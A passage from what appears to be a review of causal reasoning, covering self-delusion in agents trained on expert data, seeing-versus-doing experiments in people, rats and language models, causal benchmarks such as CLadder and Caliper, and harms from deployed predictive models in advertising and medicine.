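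A language model faces the same problem, because the words it generates are actions, while the user's words are observations. If it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers and then treats its own sentence as if it came from someone who had read the menu, it will become more confident in the guess. Training the next model on such text would reinforce the error.

### Further training on a model's own behaviour

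Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a remedy that doesn't need an expert. They let a model act, then train it further on records of its actions and their outcomes. In the prize game, half of the model's own picks would reveal a frog, so the retrained model would predict a prize with probability 1/2.

Douglas and colleagues prove this for any game of this kind. Because the model can't see θ, its choices are effectively randomised, so the records of them give P(result | do(a)) directly. The proof requires that a new θ is drawn for each game and that the model sees the true result.

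One test of the idea uses a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of its code never change, and the last five are different in every game. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they flip only the switches they need to. A small model trained on their games learns that the lock opens once an expert has finished with the last switches. When the model plays, it has to guess the last five digits, but it still predicts that the lock will open.

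| Training | Delusion measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' games only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Experts' games, then the model's own | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

The delusion measure compares the model's predictions that the lock will open with the true probabilities, and is 0 if they agree. A model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would score about 1.39. Further training reduced the measure by a factor of almost eight but hardly changed how often the model found the code, so it mainly improved the model's predictions. Random training was unsuccessful, which shows that the experts' games were still valuable.

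Douglas and colleagues treat self-delusion as the problem Zhang and colleagues had described, whereas Ortega and colleagues consider it unrelated to confounding in observations. The two problems have similar graphs, in which a hidden fact affects both the expert's action and the result. But Zhang and colleagues study a limit on performance, and here no method lets a player who can't see the prize win more than half the time on the first pick. Correcting the delusion instead changes what the player expects and what it does after finding a frog.

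### Mistaking oneself for a worse player

A model can also be wrong about who is acting. In another of Douglas and colleagues' games, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and then acts as it predicts a winner would.

One in eight of these players starts with a diamond and wins, while one in four starts with a heart and wins. The model therefore starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time. This would make sense for a player who then chose at random, but after a first diamond the model itself would always choose two more diamonds and win. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

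Further training on the model's own wins corrects this too. In its own games, starting with a diamond always wins, so the probability of a diamond among winners rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games this process converges to an optimal policy if the original players took each action at least some of the time.

They also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and asked it to play like a winner against a random opponent. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of further training. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, but the theory guarantees that only in the long run.

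Douglas and colleagues suggest that these results help explain why training chatbots with human feedback makes them more capable. Their experiments used small models and artificial games, so they don't establish this. Human ratings would correct a delusion only if the raters could tell whether the model's guess was right.

### Learning to experiment by watching

Agents can learn more about causes by imitation than these failures suggest. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents by behavioural cloning on the records of an expert experimenter. Each game linked five variables, A to E, in a new causal graph. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to choose the best way to raise a particular variable.

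D never affected E in the training games, even indirectly, but it was on the strongest route to E in the test games. The agents ran their own experiments, discovered this connection and earned close to the highest possible reward. Their choices matched the best policy more closely than they matched simple rules, such as following correlations or repeating the action that had worked best so far.

In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in each game, and a cue showed which. The agents learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had never appeared in training.

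Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. In their game, the model changed the colour, shape or texture of objects to find out which of these properties earned a reward. It was given four worked examples in which the rewarded property was always one of the same two, then tested on a game that rewarded the third. The model succeeded when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not without them.

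These results count against the view that a system trained only on passive data can never learn to use interventions. Pearl had argued that such a system remains at the level of association in the causal hierarchy. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data need not be observational, because someone who passively reads a scientific paper still learns about experiments. The agents also had to intervene for themselves during the test, because they couldn't find the new graph by observation alone.

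The results don't refute Ortega and colleagues, however. The expert experimenter's choices depended on results in the records, while the expert in the prize game relied on a fact missing from them. An agent that has done the same experiments has the information the expert would have had, so its later choices give it no false evidence. Lampinen and colleagues accept that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

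### Tests on language-model agents

A limited literature search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that directly tests self-delusion in language-model agents. Some recent papers use similar terms for other things. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) is about false statements that a model makes with high confidence, and *DelusionEval* (2026) measures chatbot behaviour linked to delusions in users.

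*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports the closest experiment. The researchers stopped agents partway through their reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence that favoured the agent's second choice. This made the agent more likely to choose that action, mainly because of what the sentence said rather than because text had been added. The effect was smaller later in the reasoning. The experiment shows that text in an agent's own reasoning can change its next action, but not that the agent treats its past actions as evidence of a hidden fact.

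A direct test could ask an agent to guess a fact it cannot know, such as which box holds a prize, and measure its confidence before and after the guess. To tell self-delusion from an agent's habit of repeating itself, researchers would also have to compare agents trained on data from informed experts with agents trained on data from people who were guessing.

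## Controlled tests on people, animals and language models

Researchers can test whether a subject distinguishes observing from intervening by using a case where the two lead to different predictions. They give the subject a causal structure, or evidence about one, and compare what it expects after observing a variable's value with what it expects after someone sets the variable to that value. A subject that relies only on correlations will expect the same thing both times.

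### People who learn by watching

Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, ran four experiments in which people learned from observations and then predicted the results of actions. The first experiment used two causal models, which we can think of as describing five substances in animals' blood. In one model, P affects H and X, both of these affect G, and X also affects S:

```
P → H → G
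P → X → G
X → S
```

The other model reverses the arrow between X and G:

```
P → H → G → X → S
P → X
```

Each substance has either a normal or a high level, and P is high in half the animals. A high level of a cause always produces a high level of its effects, so in the observations all five substances rise and fall together. The two models fit the same data but make different predictions about S.

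| What happens to H | Chance that S is high, first model | Chance that S is high, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observes a high level | 100% | 100% |
| Someone raises it with an injection | 50% | 100% |
| Someone observes a normal level | 0% | 0% |
| Someone holds it at a normal level | 50% | 50% |

Observing a high level of H shows that P is high, and therefore that X and S are high too. Injecting H removes the arrow from P to H, so it provides no information about P. In the first model, S then depends only on P, which is high half the time. In the second model, the injection also raises S, through G and X. This model is a control, because a participant who assumed that interventions have weaker effects would get it wrong.

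Waldmann and Hagmayer found that people made different predictions for observing and intervening, and that the differences reflected the causal model. The experiments included both certain and uncertain causal links, and people's predictions also varied with the strength of the links.

Theories that explain causal learning by association are hard to reconcile with this result. In one such theory, people learn what to expect by classical conditioning, as a dog learns that a bell precedes food, and learn what their actions do by trying them. The participants had not tried any actions, so under this theory they would have had no basis for predicting the result of an injection. If they had carried over the associations they learned by watching, they would have predicted a high level of S after an injection in both models.

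However, Waldmann and Hagmayer told the participants which variables caused which, so the experiments show that people can carry out something like graph surgery on a graph they already have, but didn't test whether people can find the graph themselves. In other studies that Waldmann and Hagmayer describe, people who had to work out the structure did somewhat better when they could intervene than when they only watched, but they still performed far below the ideal.

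### Preventing an event and choosing an action

In *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning* (2002), Sloman and Lagnado reported four studies of how people answer counterfactual questions about causes. In a 2005 paper, they directly compared observation with prevention. Participants read that A causes B most of the time, that B causes C most of the time, and that A and C both happened. They then considered what would follow if B had not happened.

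If B simply failed to occur, its absence is evidence that A didn't occur either, but if someone prevented B, its absence is not evidence about A. Participants were more likely to conclude that A had happened in the second case, as graph surgery predicts.

These questions concern actions in general. For the debate over decision theory, it matters more whether people also treat a deliberate choice as an intervention. According to Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, the psychologists York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman tested this in 2009 with two structures that imply the same correlations:

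```
action → M → outcome
action ← M → outcome
```

Suppose the action is jogging, M is sleeping well and the outcome is a good mood. Suppose also that half of all people jog, and that 80% of joggers and 20% of other people sleep well. Someone who sees a jogger should give an 80% chance that the jogger sleeps well, whichever structure is right. But if a person decides to jog, the chance that they sleep well is 80% if jogging improves sleep, and only 50% if good sleep makes people jog.

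Hagmayer and Sloman's participants followed this pattern. When they observed the action, their judgements about M were the same for both structures. When someone deliberately chose the action, or an outside force compelled it, they considered M more likely in the structure where the action caused it. Related experiments by Hagmayer and Sloman, and later by Hagmayer and Meder, had similar results.

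People who reason this way wouldn't treat a decision to smoke as evidence of a lesion, which fits causal decision theory. But the result doesn't show that they mentally delete an arrow, because they might get the same answers by conditioning on a different event, a free decision to jog, as Glymour and Meek suggested. The experiment also had no predictor, so we can't infer from it what the participants would do in Newcomb's problem.

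### Where people go wrong

People's causal judgements generally move in the right direction but not far enough, which Ambuehl and colleagues report as the main finding of a large experimental literature. They add that people who learn probabilities from experience tend to do better than those who read a description of them.

People also misjudge blocked paths. In a causal chain, knowing the middle variable's value should make the first variable irrelevant to the last. But in a 2014 study by the psychologist Bob Rehder, people who were told the middle variable's value still considered the last variable more likely when the first was present. Someone who reasons this way could overestimate an action's effect by expecting it to work through a path that another intervention has already blocked.

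Some of these apparent errors may be correct inferences from a different graph. In one of Park and Sloman's experiments, participants considered two effects of living in Africa, wearing sunglasses and wearing long sleeves. In one version, people wear both because of strong sunlight. In the other, they wear sunglasses because of the sunlight but long sleeves to protect against malaria. The stated graph is the same in both, with one cause and two effects, so once participants know the cause, the absence of one effect should not change their estimate of the other.

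Across several examples of this kind, learning that one effect was absent lowered the average estimate for the other from 75.8 to 66.5 when the two effects shared a mechanism, but only from 75.1 to 72.0 when they didn't. The participants had apparently added the sunlight to the graph as another common cause. An experimenter who scores answers against the stated graph would count the lower estimates as a failure of causal reasoning, although they could equally be a sign that participants were reasoning causally.

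### Rats that cause a tone

Waldmann, Hagmayer and Blaisdell (2006) argue in *Beyond the Information Given* that knowing only correlations would not let anyone distinguish observational from interventional inferences. If so, an animal that makes this distinction must know more than correlations. Animals can't answer questions, so researchers have to infer an animal's expectations from its behavior.

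In a 2006 experiment, Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light came before a tone and also before food. The light was a common cause of both, just as air pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm. Hearing the tone therefore gives a rat some reason to expect food, unless the rat produced the tone itself by pressing a lever. The rats searched for food less when they had produced the tone themselves, which the researchers interpreted as causal reasoning.

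Dwyer, Starns and Honey questioned this interpretation in 2009. A rat can't look in the food tray while pressing a lever, so it might search less simply because it is busy. Separating the two explanations requires comparing different causal structures, as Waldmann and Hagmayer did with people. If a sound leads directly to food, a rat that reasons causally should search just as much after producing the sound itself as after hearing it without pressing the lever. If lever pressing merely interferes with searching, the rat should search less in this case too, although a strong expectation of food might partly hide the effect. People's answers are easier to interpret than rats' behaviour, because answering a question about an injection doesn't interfere with the prediction.

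### Causal questions without familiar names

The CLadder benchmark (Jin et al., 2023) tests language models on about 10,000 yes/no questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals, the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Each question comes from a structural causal model, so its correct answer can be calculated. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 62% and the much smaller LLaMA-1 scored 44%, while guessing would score about 50%.

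One question is whether taking a drug increases the chance of freckles. Doctors assigned some patients to the drug. Of those patients, 59% took it and 29% had freckles. Of the others, 18% took it and 30% had freckles. If the assignment affects freckles only by changing who takes the drug, and shares no hidden cause with freckles, then the answer is no, because the assignment raised drug use by 41 percentage points and freckles were slightly less common among the assigned patients.

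A model could also answer "no" without any calculation, because drugs rarely cause freckles. To find out how much models depend on such knowledge, Yu and Zhou replaced the names of the variables with symbols such as X1 and X2. They intended this to leave the graph, the probabilities and the right answer unchanged. The table shows average accuracy.

| Models | Type of question | Original names | Symbols |
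|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | observation | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Five small open models | intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Five small open models | counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% |
| Nine large open models | intervention | 64.2% | 57.5% |

The small models have between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, and the large ones have at least 70 billion. Eight of the nine large models did worse with symbols, so size alone did not remove the problem. For the small models, the loss was greatest on direct questions about whether one thing increases another, where accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.3%. The loss also depended on the subject. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and by 12.1 on questions about smoking, both common subjects in training text, but rose by 8.8 points on questions about water.

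Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little sign of structural causal reasoning without familiar words. The results support part of this conclusion, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

Yu and Zhou argue that symbols can't simply have made the questions harder, because accuracy on observational questions didn't fall. But the models were already guessing on those questions, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall.

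Replacing the names also damaged some questions. A question about whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring became "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" In the appendix's version of the freckles question, X3 stands for freckles, but the final sentence is about X2, which had replaced "treatment". If the model saw the question in this form, its wrong answer is weak evidence about its causal reasoning.

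Better evidence comes from a part of CLadder that uses invented words. Two of the small models gave the same answer to nearly all of its interventional questions, and the other three scored near chance. These low scores suggest that the models depended on familiar words. Replacing the invented words with symbols made almost no difference on average, which is unsurprising because the scores were already so low.

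Yu and Zhou also mostly scored the first word a model would produce, so it had no chance to write out a calculation. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, lost only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. One small model, Qwen2.5-14B, reached 72.2% on the questions with symbols after seeing five worked examples, compared with 64.0% on the original questions without examples. So at least some of the failures occurred because models didn't use an ability they had. Yu and Zhou limit their claim to models that answer without examples, and tested no closed commercial models.

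They also report larger losses on two other benchmarks. On CRASS, which asks what would have happened in everyday situations, the large models' scores fell from 91.6% to 62.0%. This is weaker evidence, because they replaced every noun and CRASS questions don't supply a graph or probabilities. A person couldn't say what would have happened if a glass had fallen either, without knowing that the object was a glass.

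CLadder gives the model the probabilities it needs, but a user who asks about a real treatment may not. Plečko and colleagues tested what language models know about the statistics of the US population, including health, income and education, and found that the models performed poorly overall. Even a model with perfect causal reasoning could therefore choose the correct formula but fill it in with inaccurate probabilities.

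### Records that contradict experiments

In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested whether training a language model on more interventional data helps it answer interventional questions. The model was small, with 25.7 million parameters, and was trained from scratch on artificial worlds instead of ordinary text.

In each test world, X raises Y, but a hidden variable Z raises X and lowers Y strongly enough to make X and Y negatively correlated, as with treatment and recovery in the hospital's records. The model reads four records from a world and predicts Y for several values of do(X). It has the direction right if its predictions rise with X.

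Xun first varied the share of interventional examples in the training data, while the records the model read before each question remained purely observational.

| Interventional share of training data | Tests with the right direction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% |

The scores are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each comes from only ten worlds, so the differences between rows mean little. Still, the scores do not improve steadily. The predicted effect grew in size with the interventional share, from 0.169 to 0.384, but its direction stayed negative. The model had learned that changing X matters, but it took the direction from the correlation in the records.

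The hidden Z helps explain this result, because without Z, observational records don't identify the effect of X on Y. More interventional training could teach the model what effects are typical in such worlds, but it couldn't add the missing information about a particular world. Xun therefore also trained models that took the results of experiments on X as input, using only interventional training examples, and tested each model on 50 worlds.

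| Records the model reads | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The model in the middle row received experimental results but often followed the observations instead. Doubling the number of experiments didn't help, but removing the observations at test time did, without further training. The model then got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. In another test with four experiments, it was right in 31 of 37 worlds after reading one observation, 22 after reading two and 17 after reading four. The model could evidently use experiments, but observations in the same input interfered.

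The 41 correct answers in the last row need a qualification. X raised Y in all 50 worlds, so a model that always predicted a positive effect would have scored 50. Xun checked for this by converting CLadder's causal models into the same format. In 27 worlds where the true effect was negative, the model that read only experiments predicted a positive effect 24 times. After retraining with a mix of positive and negative effects, it could identify the effect's direction from experiments in worlds like those it had trained on, but it still tended to answer "positive" on CLadder.

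Xun also repeated the comparison with larger models, of 0.93 billion parameters. The model that read both kinds of record got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for the model that read only experiments. But the first was right in only 12 worlds and the second in only 14, because both mostly predicted almost no effect. The larger models therefore still showed the interference. They were also worse at using experiments, and Xun couldn't determine why.

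These models were trained only on tables of numbers, so the results may not carry over to commercial language models. But they give a reason to test whether an AI agent that reads company logs alongside the results of a small trial gives both the same kind of weight. If it does, a long log could outweigh the trial that would have corrected it.

### Predicting what happens in a photograph

Gao, Wu and Chang (2026), in *CCRV-Bench*, tested more capable models on photographs. The benchmark has 800 plain questions about 100 everyday scenes, and a quarter of them ask about interventions, such as what would happen to an object if someone let go of it. GPT-5.1 scored the answers, giving one third of the credit for identifying the right objects, two thirds if the answer also gave the right mechanism, and full credit if the conclusion was correct too.

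GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% on plain intervention questions. Gao and colleagues then gave it four altered versions of each question, and its average score fell to 76.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 92.7% to 78.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 93.0% to 56.9%. Across all 14 models, scores fell by an average of 22.3 points on intervention questions and 12.7 points on questions that only asked which object was affecting which.

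What this drop means depends on how the questions changed. The next table gives GPT-5.5's scores for each version over all four types of causal question. In a separate check, Gao and colleagues supplied the answer to three of the altered versions.

| Version of the question | Score | Score when the model also received the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.3% | not tested |
| Labels such as "Node_A" replace the names of objects | 77.0% | 80.6% |
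| The model must also give the coordinates of an object | 75.5% | 80.8% |
| The model must also reject a false claim about the photo | 97.7% | not tested |
| The answer has a strict word limit and no punctuation | 65.7% | 83.2% |

The largest loss came from the word limit, which in one example allowed only four words. Naming two objects, a mechanism and a result in four words is hard, so an answer could lose credit for what it left out. Even when GPT-5.5 was given the answer, it scored between 80% and 84%, less than on the plain questions. Much of the drop therefore comes from labels, coordinates and brevity rather than causal reasoning. Gao and colleagues caution against attributing every loss to causal inference.

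GPT-5.5's high scores on the plain questions show that it can usually predict the physical result of a described action, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it can tell observing a variable from setting it. Unlike the blood-substance experiment, it has no pairs of questions in which the two lead to different answers. If a man lets go of a frisbee, for example, it falls, and there is no misleading correlation to ignore. Without the photographs, GPT-5.5 still gave a correct conclusion to about 65% of the plain questions, because common sense is often enough to guess what happens.

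### From answering a question to choosing an action

All three language-model tests specify which variable someone sets, but an agent has to recognise for itself that its own output sets a variable. A model could correctly answer that a random pick doesn't reveal where a prize is, yet make the error of self-delusion by treating its own pick as evidence when it plays. The tests would not detect this error because someone else always acts in their questions.

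An agent can also choose well without being able to answer causal questions, as a rat might. The theorems on capable agents show that a policy can contain causal information that a researcher can recover from its choices, and they don't require that the agent can state it. A low score on CLadder therefore doesn't prove that a system would act badly in a setting where it had trained thoroughly.

An agent can also handle interventions correctly and still choose badly because it has the wrong graph. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an example by the economist Ran Spiegler, known as the Dieter's Dilemma. A food supplement hides a harmless symptom of a disease but doesn't affect the disease. The dieter mistakes the symptom for the cause:

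```
true graph:     supplement → symptom ← disease
dieter's graph: supplement → symptom → disease
```

For illustration, suppose that the disease is present on half of all days, that the dieter takes the supplement on a random half of days, and that the symptom appears whenever the disease is present and the dieter hasn't taken the supplement. The disease is then present on every day with the symptom and on a third of the days without it. The symptom never appears on days with the supplement, and appears on half of the other days. By the dieter's graph, the chance of disease is

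- with the supplement: 1/3
- without it: 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 2/3

The supplement seems to halve the risk but has no effect. The dieter would pass a test on calculating effects from a given graph, because the dieter reasons correctly but starts from the wrong graph.

The dieter's own behaviour also changes the evidence. A dieter who never takes the supplement sees the symptom and the disease always occur together, and concludes that the supplement would prevent the disease completely. Taking it more often weakens the correlation and makes the supplement look less useful. If it has a moderate cost, the dieter may settle on taking it some of the time. None of the question-and-answer tests includes this feedback, because the model's answers don't affect the data it sees next.

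Researchers could test an agent's choices by letting it act and scoring the results. For example, they could give an agent the hospital's records, including each case's severity, and ask it to set the treatment policy for new patients. An agent that compared only overall recovery rates would stop treating people, while one that adjusted for severity would treat everyone. Researchers could then replace the word "treatment" with a symbol, as in Caliper, or add a small trial to the records, as in Xun's experiments, and see whether the agent's patients did better or worse.

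## What systems in use show

Many companies and hospitals use predictions learned from records to decide what to do. Measuring how far such a prediction is from the effect of acting on it also requires an experiment. Online advertising offers the clearest comparisons, because a company can withhold an ad from a random group of people and count what those people buy.

### Search ads at eBay

A company that pays for search ads can count the people who click on them and then buy something. But people who search for a shop may already be planning to buy from it, so intent is a confounder:

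```
click ← intent → purchase
click → purchase
```

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, measured the effect of paid search ads in a series of large field experiments at eBay. The returns were only a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested. In the most extreme case, ads for searches that included a brand name had no measurable short-term benefit.

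Suppose 100 people search for "eBay" and then buy something, and 60 of them arrive through the ad. The records show 60 sales from the ad. If eBay removes the ad and those 60 people click the free link below it instead, there are still 100 sales, so the ad caused none of them.

### Experiments at Facebook

A company could try to correct for intent by adjusting for what it knows about each person. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested this on 663 Facebook advertising experiments that ran in the United States from late 2019. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included about 7.4 million users.

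Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group or a control group. Users in the control group never saw the ad. When the ad won the auction for a place on their screens, Facebook showed them the runner-up instead. In the test group, typically 77% of users saw the ad at least once. Which users saw it was not random, because active users had more chances to see it and Facebook's delivery system favoured people it predicted would respond.

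To imitate a company that had run no experiment, Gordon and colleagues then ignored the control group and compared users in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, recent activity, earlier purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how each user would respond. They used two methods, both of which rely on the same assumption as the back-door formula:

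- Propensity score matching estimates each user's probability of seeing the ad, sorts users into 100 groups by this probability, and compares users within each group.
- Double machine learning also predicts what each user will do, and combines the two predictions in a way that reduces bias from errors in either.

The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the ad increased an outcome among people who saw it.

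| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

These errors are large enough to reverse a decision. If an ad has to raise sales by 15% to break even, a company that relied on either method would typically keep running it at a loss.

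The company couldn't solve this by scaling down every estimate, because the errors went in both directions. Among the campaigns with the largest effects on early steps, the median lift in the experiments was 235%. But a quarter of the double machine learning estimates for those campaigns were below −84%, which would mean that the ads drove most customers away.

For about four in five of the 1,673 outcomes, each adjustment method came closer to the experimental result than a plain comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the ad. But even double machine learning removed at least 80% of the plain comparison's error for only 20% to 42% of outcomes, depending on the step.

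Gordon and colleagues consider this more a problem with the data than with the methods. Who sees an ad depends on the details of each auction, which advertising platforms typically don't keep. Gordon and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who bid through his own system, kept the data from each auction and recovered the experimental effect. Developers who record everything an AI agent's policy uses to choose an action could adjust for it in the same way.

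Gordon and colleagues disclose that two of the three researchers worked for Facebook three hours a week so that they could use the data, and that the third works for its parent company and owns its stock. Facebook offers advertisers these experiments for free, so it may benefit from the conclusion that experiments are necessary. But the results also imply that its ads work less well than advertisers' own estimates suggest.

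The experiments measure the gap between the two kinds of estimate, but they don't show how well the delivery system chooses who sees an ad, because they measure the effect only on the people the system chose. The system ranks ads partly by the probability that a user will respond after seeing them. Suppose one user buys with probability 10% whether or not she sees an ad, while another buys with probability 3% if he sees it and 1% if he doesn't. A system that ranked by the probability of buying would show the ad to the first user, even though it would affect only the second.

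The delivery system is a kind of recommender, but the experiments recorded purchases and similar actions, not opinions, so they don't show whether recommended posts polarise users. A limited literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that makes the same comparison for a recommender of posts or videos.

### A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they planned to treat low-risk patients outside hospital. One model learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk.

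The pattern was real. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the project, explains that doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. Patients with asthma also tended to seek help sooner.

```
asthma → intensive care → death
asthma → death
```

The prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but the plan would have changed that care. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, 20% would die if they stayed at home, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records would rate patients with asthma as lower risk than the others. If the hospital then sent them home, their death rate would rise from 5% to 20%.

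More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, just as they wouldn't at the clinic that gave one treatment only to its oldest patients. Adding intensive care to the model as a variable might not help either if almost every patient with asthma received it.

The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers thought it too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler model whose weights people can read. The case shows how an accurate prediction could have led to a harmful action. The network was never used on patients, so it harmed no one, and nobody measured how many patients it would have harmed.

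### Models that stay accurate while harming patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's predictions can become more accurate after a hospital starts using it, despite such a mistake. So the hospital may not notice the mistake by checking accuracy.

In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to reduce overtreatment because of the side effects. It builds a model that uses how fast a tumour grows to predict whether the patient will survive six months, then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so these are the patients who benefit from it.

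Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and that radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing ones. The model predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones, which matches the hospital's records.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survivors per 1,000 patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
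| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 500 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 400 | 0.71 |
| No one | 60% | 20% | 400 | 0.71 |
| Only patients with fast-growing tumours | 60% | 40% | 500 | 0.60 |

AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates patients who survive from patients who die. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. With a model that gives only two different predictions, one can calculate it with a formula from van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint:

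AUC = ½ · (share of survivors with the better prediction + share of deaths with the worse prediction)

When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's score is ½ · (300/500 + 300/500) = 0.60. When only patients with slow-growing tumours get it, the score is ½ · (300/400 + 400/600), or about 0.71. The model appears to have improved because the two groups' outcomes are further apart, but 100 more patients in every 1,000 die.

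The opposite can happen too. If the hospital had treated no one before, and then used the model to find and treat patients with a poor prognosis, it would save 100 patients in every 1,000. The AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60, and a manager who looked only at accuracy might withdraw the model even though it was saving lives.

Hospitals can also check calibration, which is whether 40% of the patients with a predicted survival of 40% survive. In the first example, only 20% of them do once the hospital stops treating them, so this check would detect the change. But calibration also fails when a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. A model that is perfectly calibrated both times has therefore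 made no difference to anyone's outcome.

The proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations, harmful models also appeared without extreme treatment effects, and their AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Because all the data were simulated, the results show that this kind of harm is possible but don't measure how often it occurs.

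Doctors use predictions to decide whom to treat. Prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, for example, are meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't claim that these scores have harmed anyone. Showing harm would require evidence about what happens to similar patients who get the treatment. They suggest that a model's poor accuracy in use may be a sign of success, and that this could change how people read results such as a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model. Without an experiment, the accuracy figures can't show whether such a model predicts poorly or prompts treatment that prevents the outcomes it predicted.

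### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast that oil prices will rise can make people buy oil immediately and push the price up, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied predictions that affect what they predict in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their framework, the distribution of the data depends on which model someone deploys. In causal notation, that distribution is P(data | do(deploy the model)).

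They distinguish two things one might want from a model:

- A stable model has the lowest error on the data that result from its own use. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.
- An optimal model has the lowest error when one judges every model on the data that would result from that model's use.

Suppose a lender can't tell its borrowers apart, so it predicts the same probability of default, q, for all of them. It charges more interest when q is higher, which makes repayment harder, and the actual default rate is 0.24 + 0.4 · q. If the lender first predicts 0, 24% of borrowers default. It then retrains the model to predict 24% and raises its interest rate, and 33.6% default. The next round gives about 37.4%, and the figures approach 40%, where the prediction matches the result.

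The error in the table is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan.

| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 0.240 |
| 20% (optimal) | 32% | 0.232 |
| 40% (stable) | 40% | 0.240 |

The optimal model underestimates the risk, but its error is lower because fewer borrowers default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable model that is close to an optimal one.

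But "optimal" refers only to prediction error. The lender would have the fewest defaults if it predicted 0%. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. If the hospital treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, this model is stable and optimal by squared error, although 100 more patients per 1,000 die than if the hospital treated everyone.

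Retraining can also remove the evidence that would correct a mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of them receive it. The paper notes that few hospitals have adopted such models and that there is little evidence that they improve outcomes.

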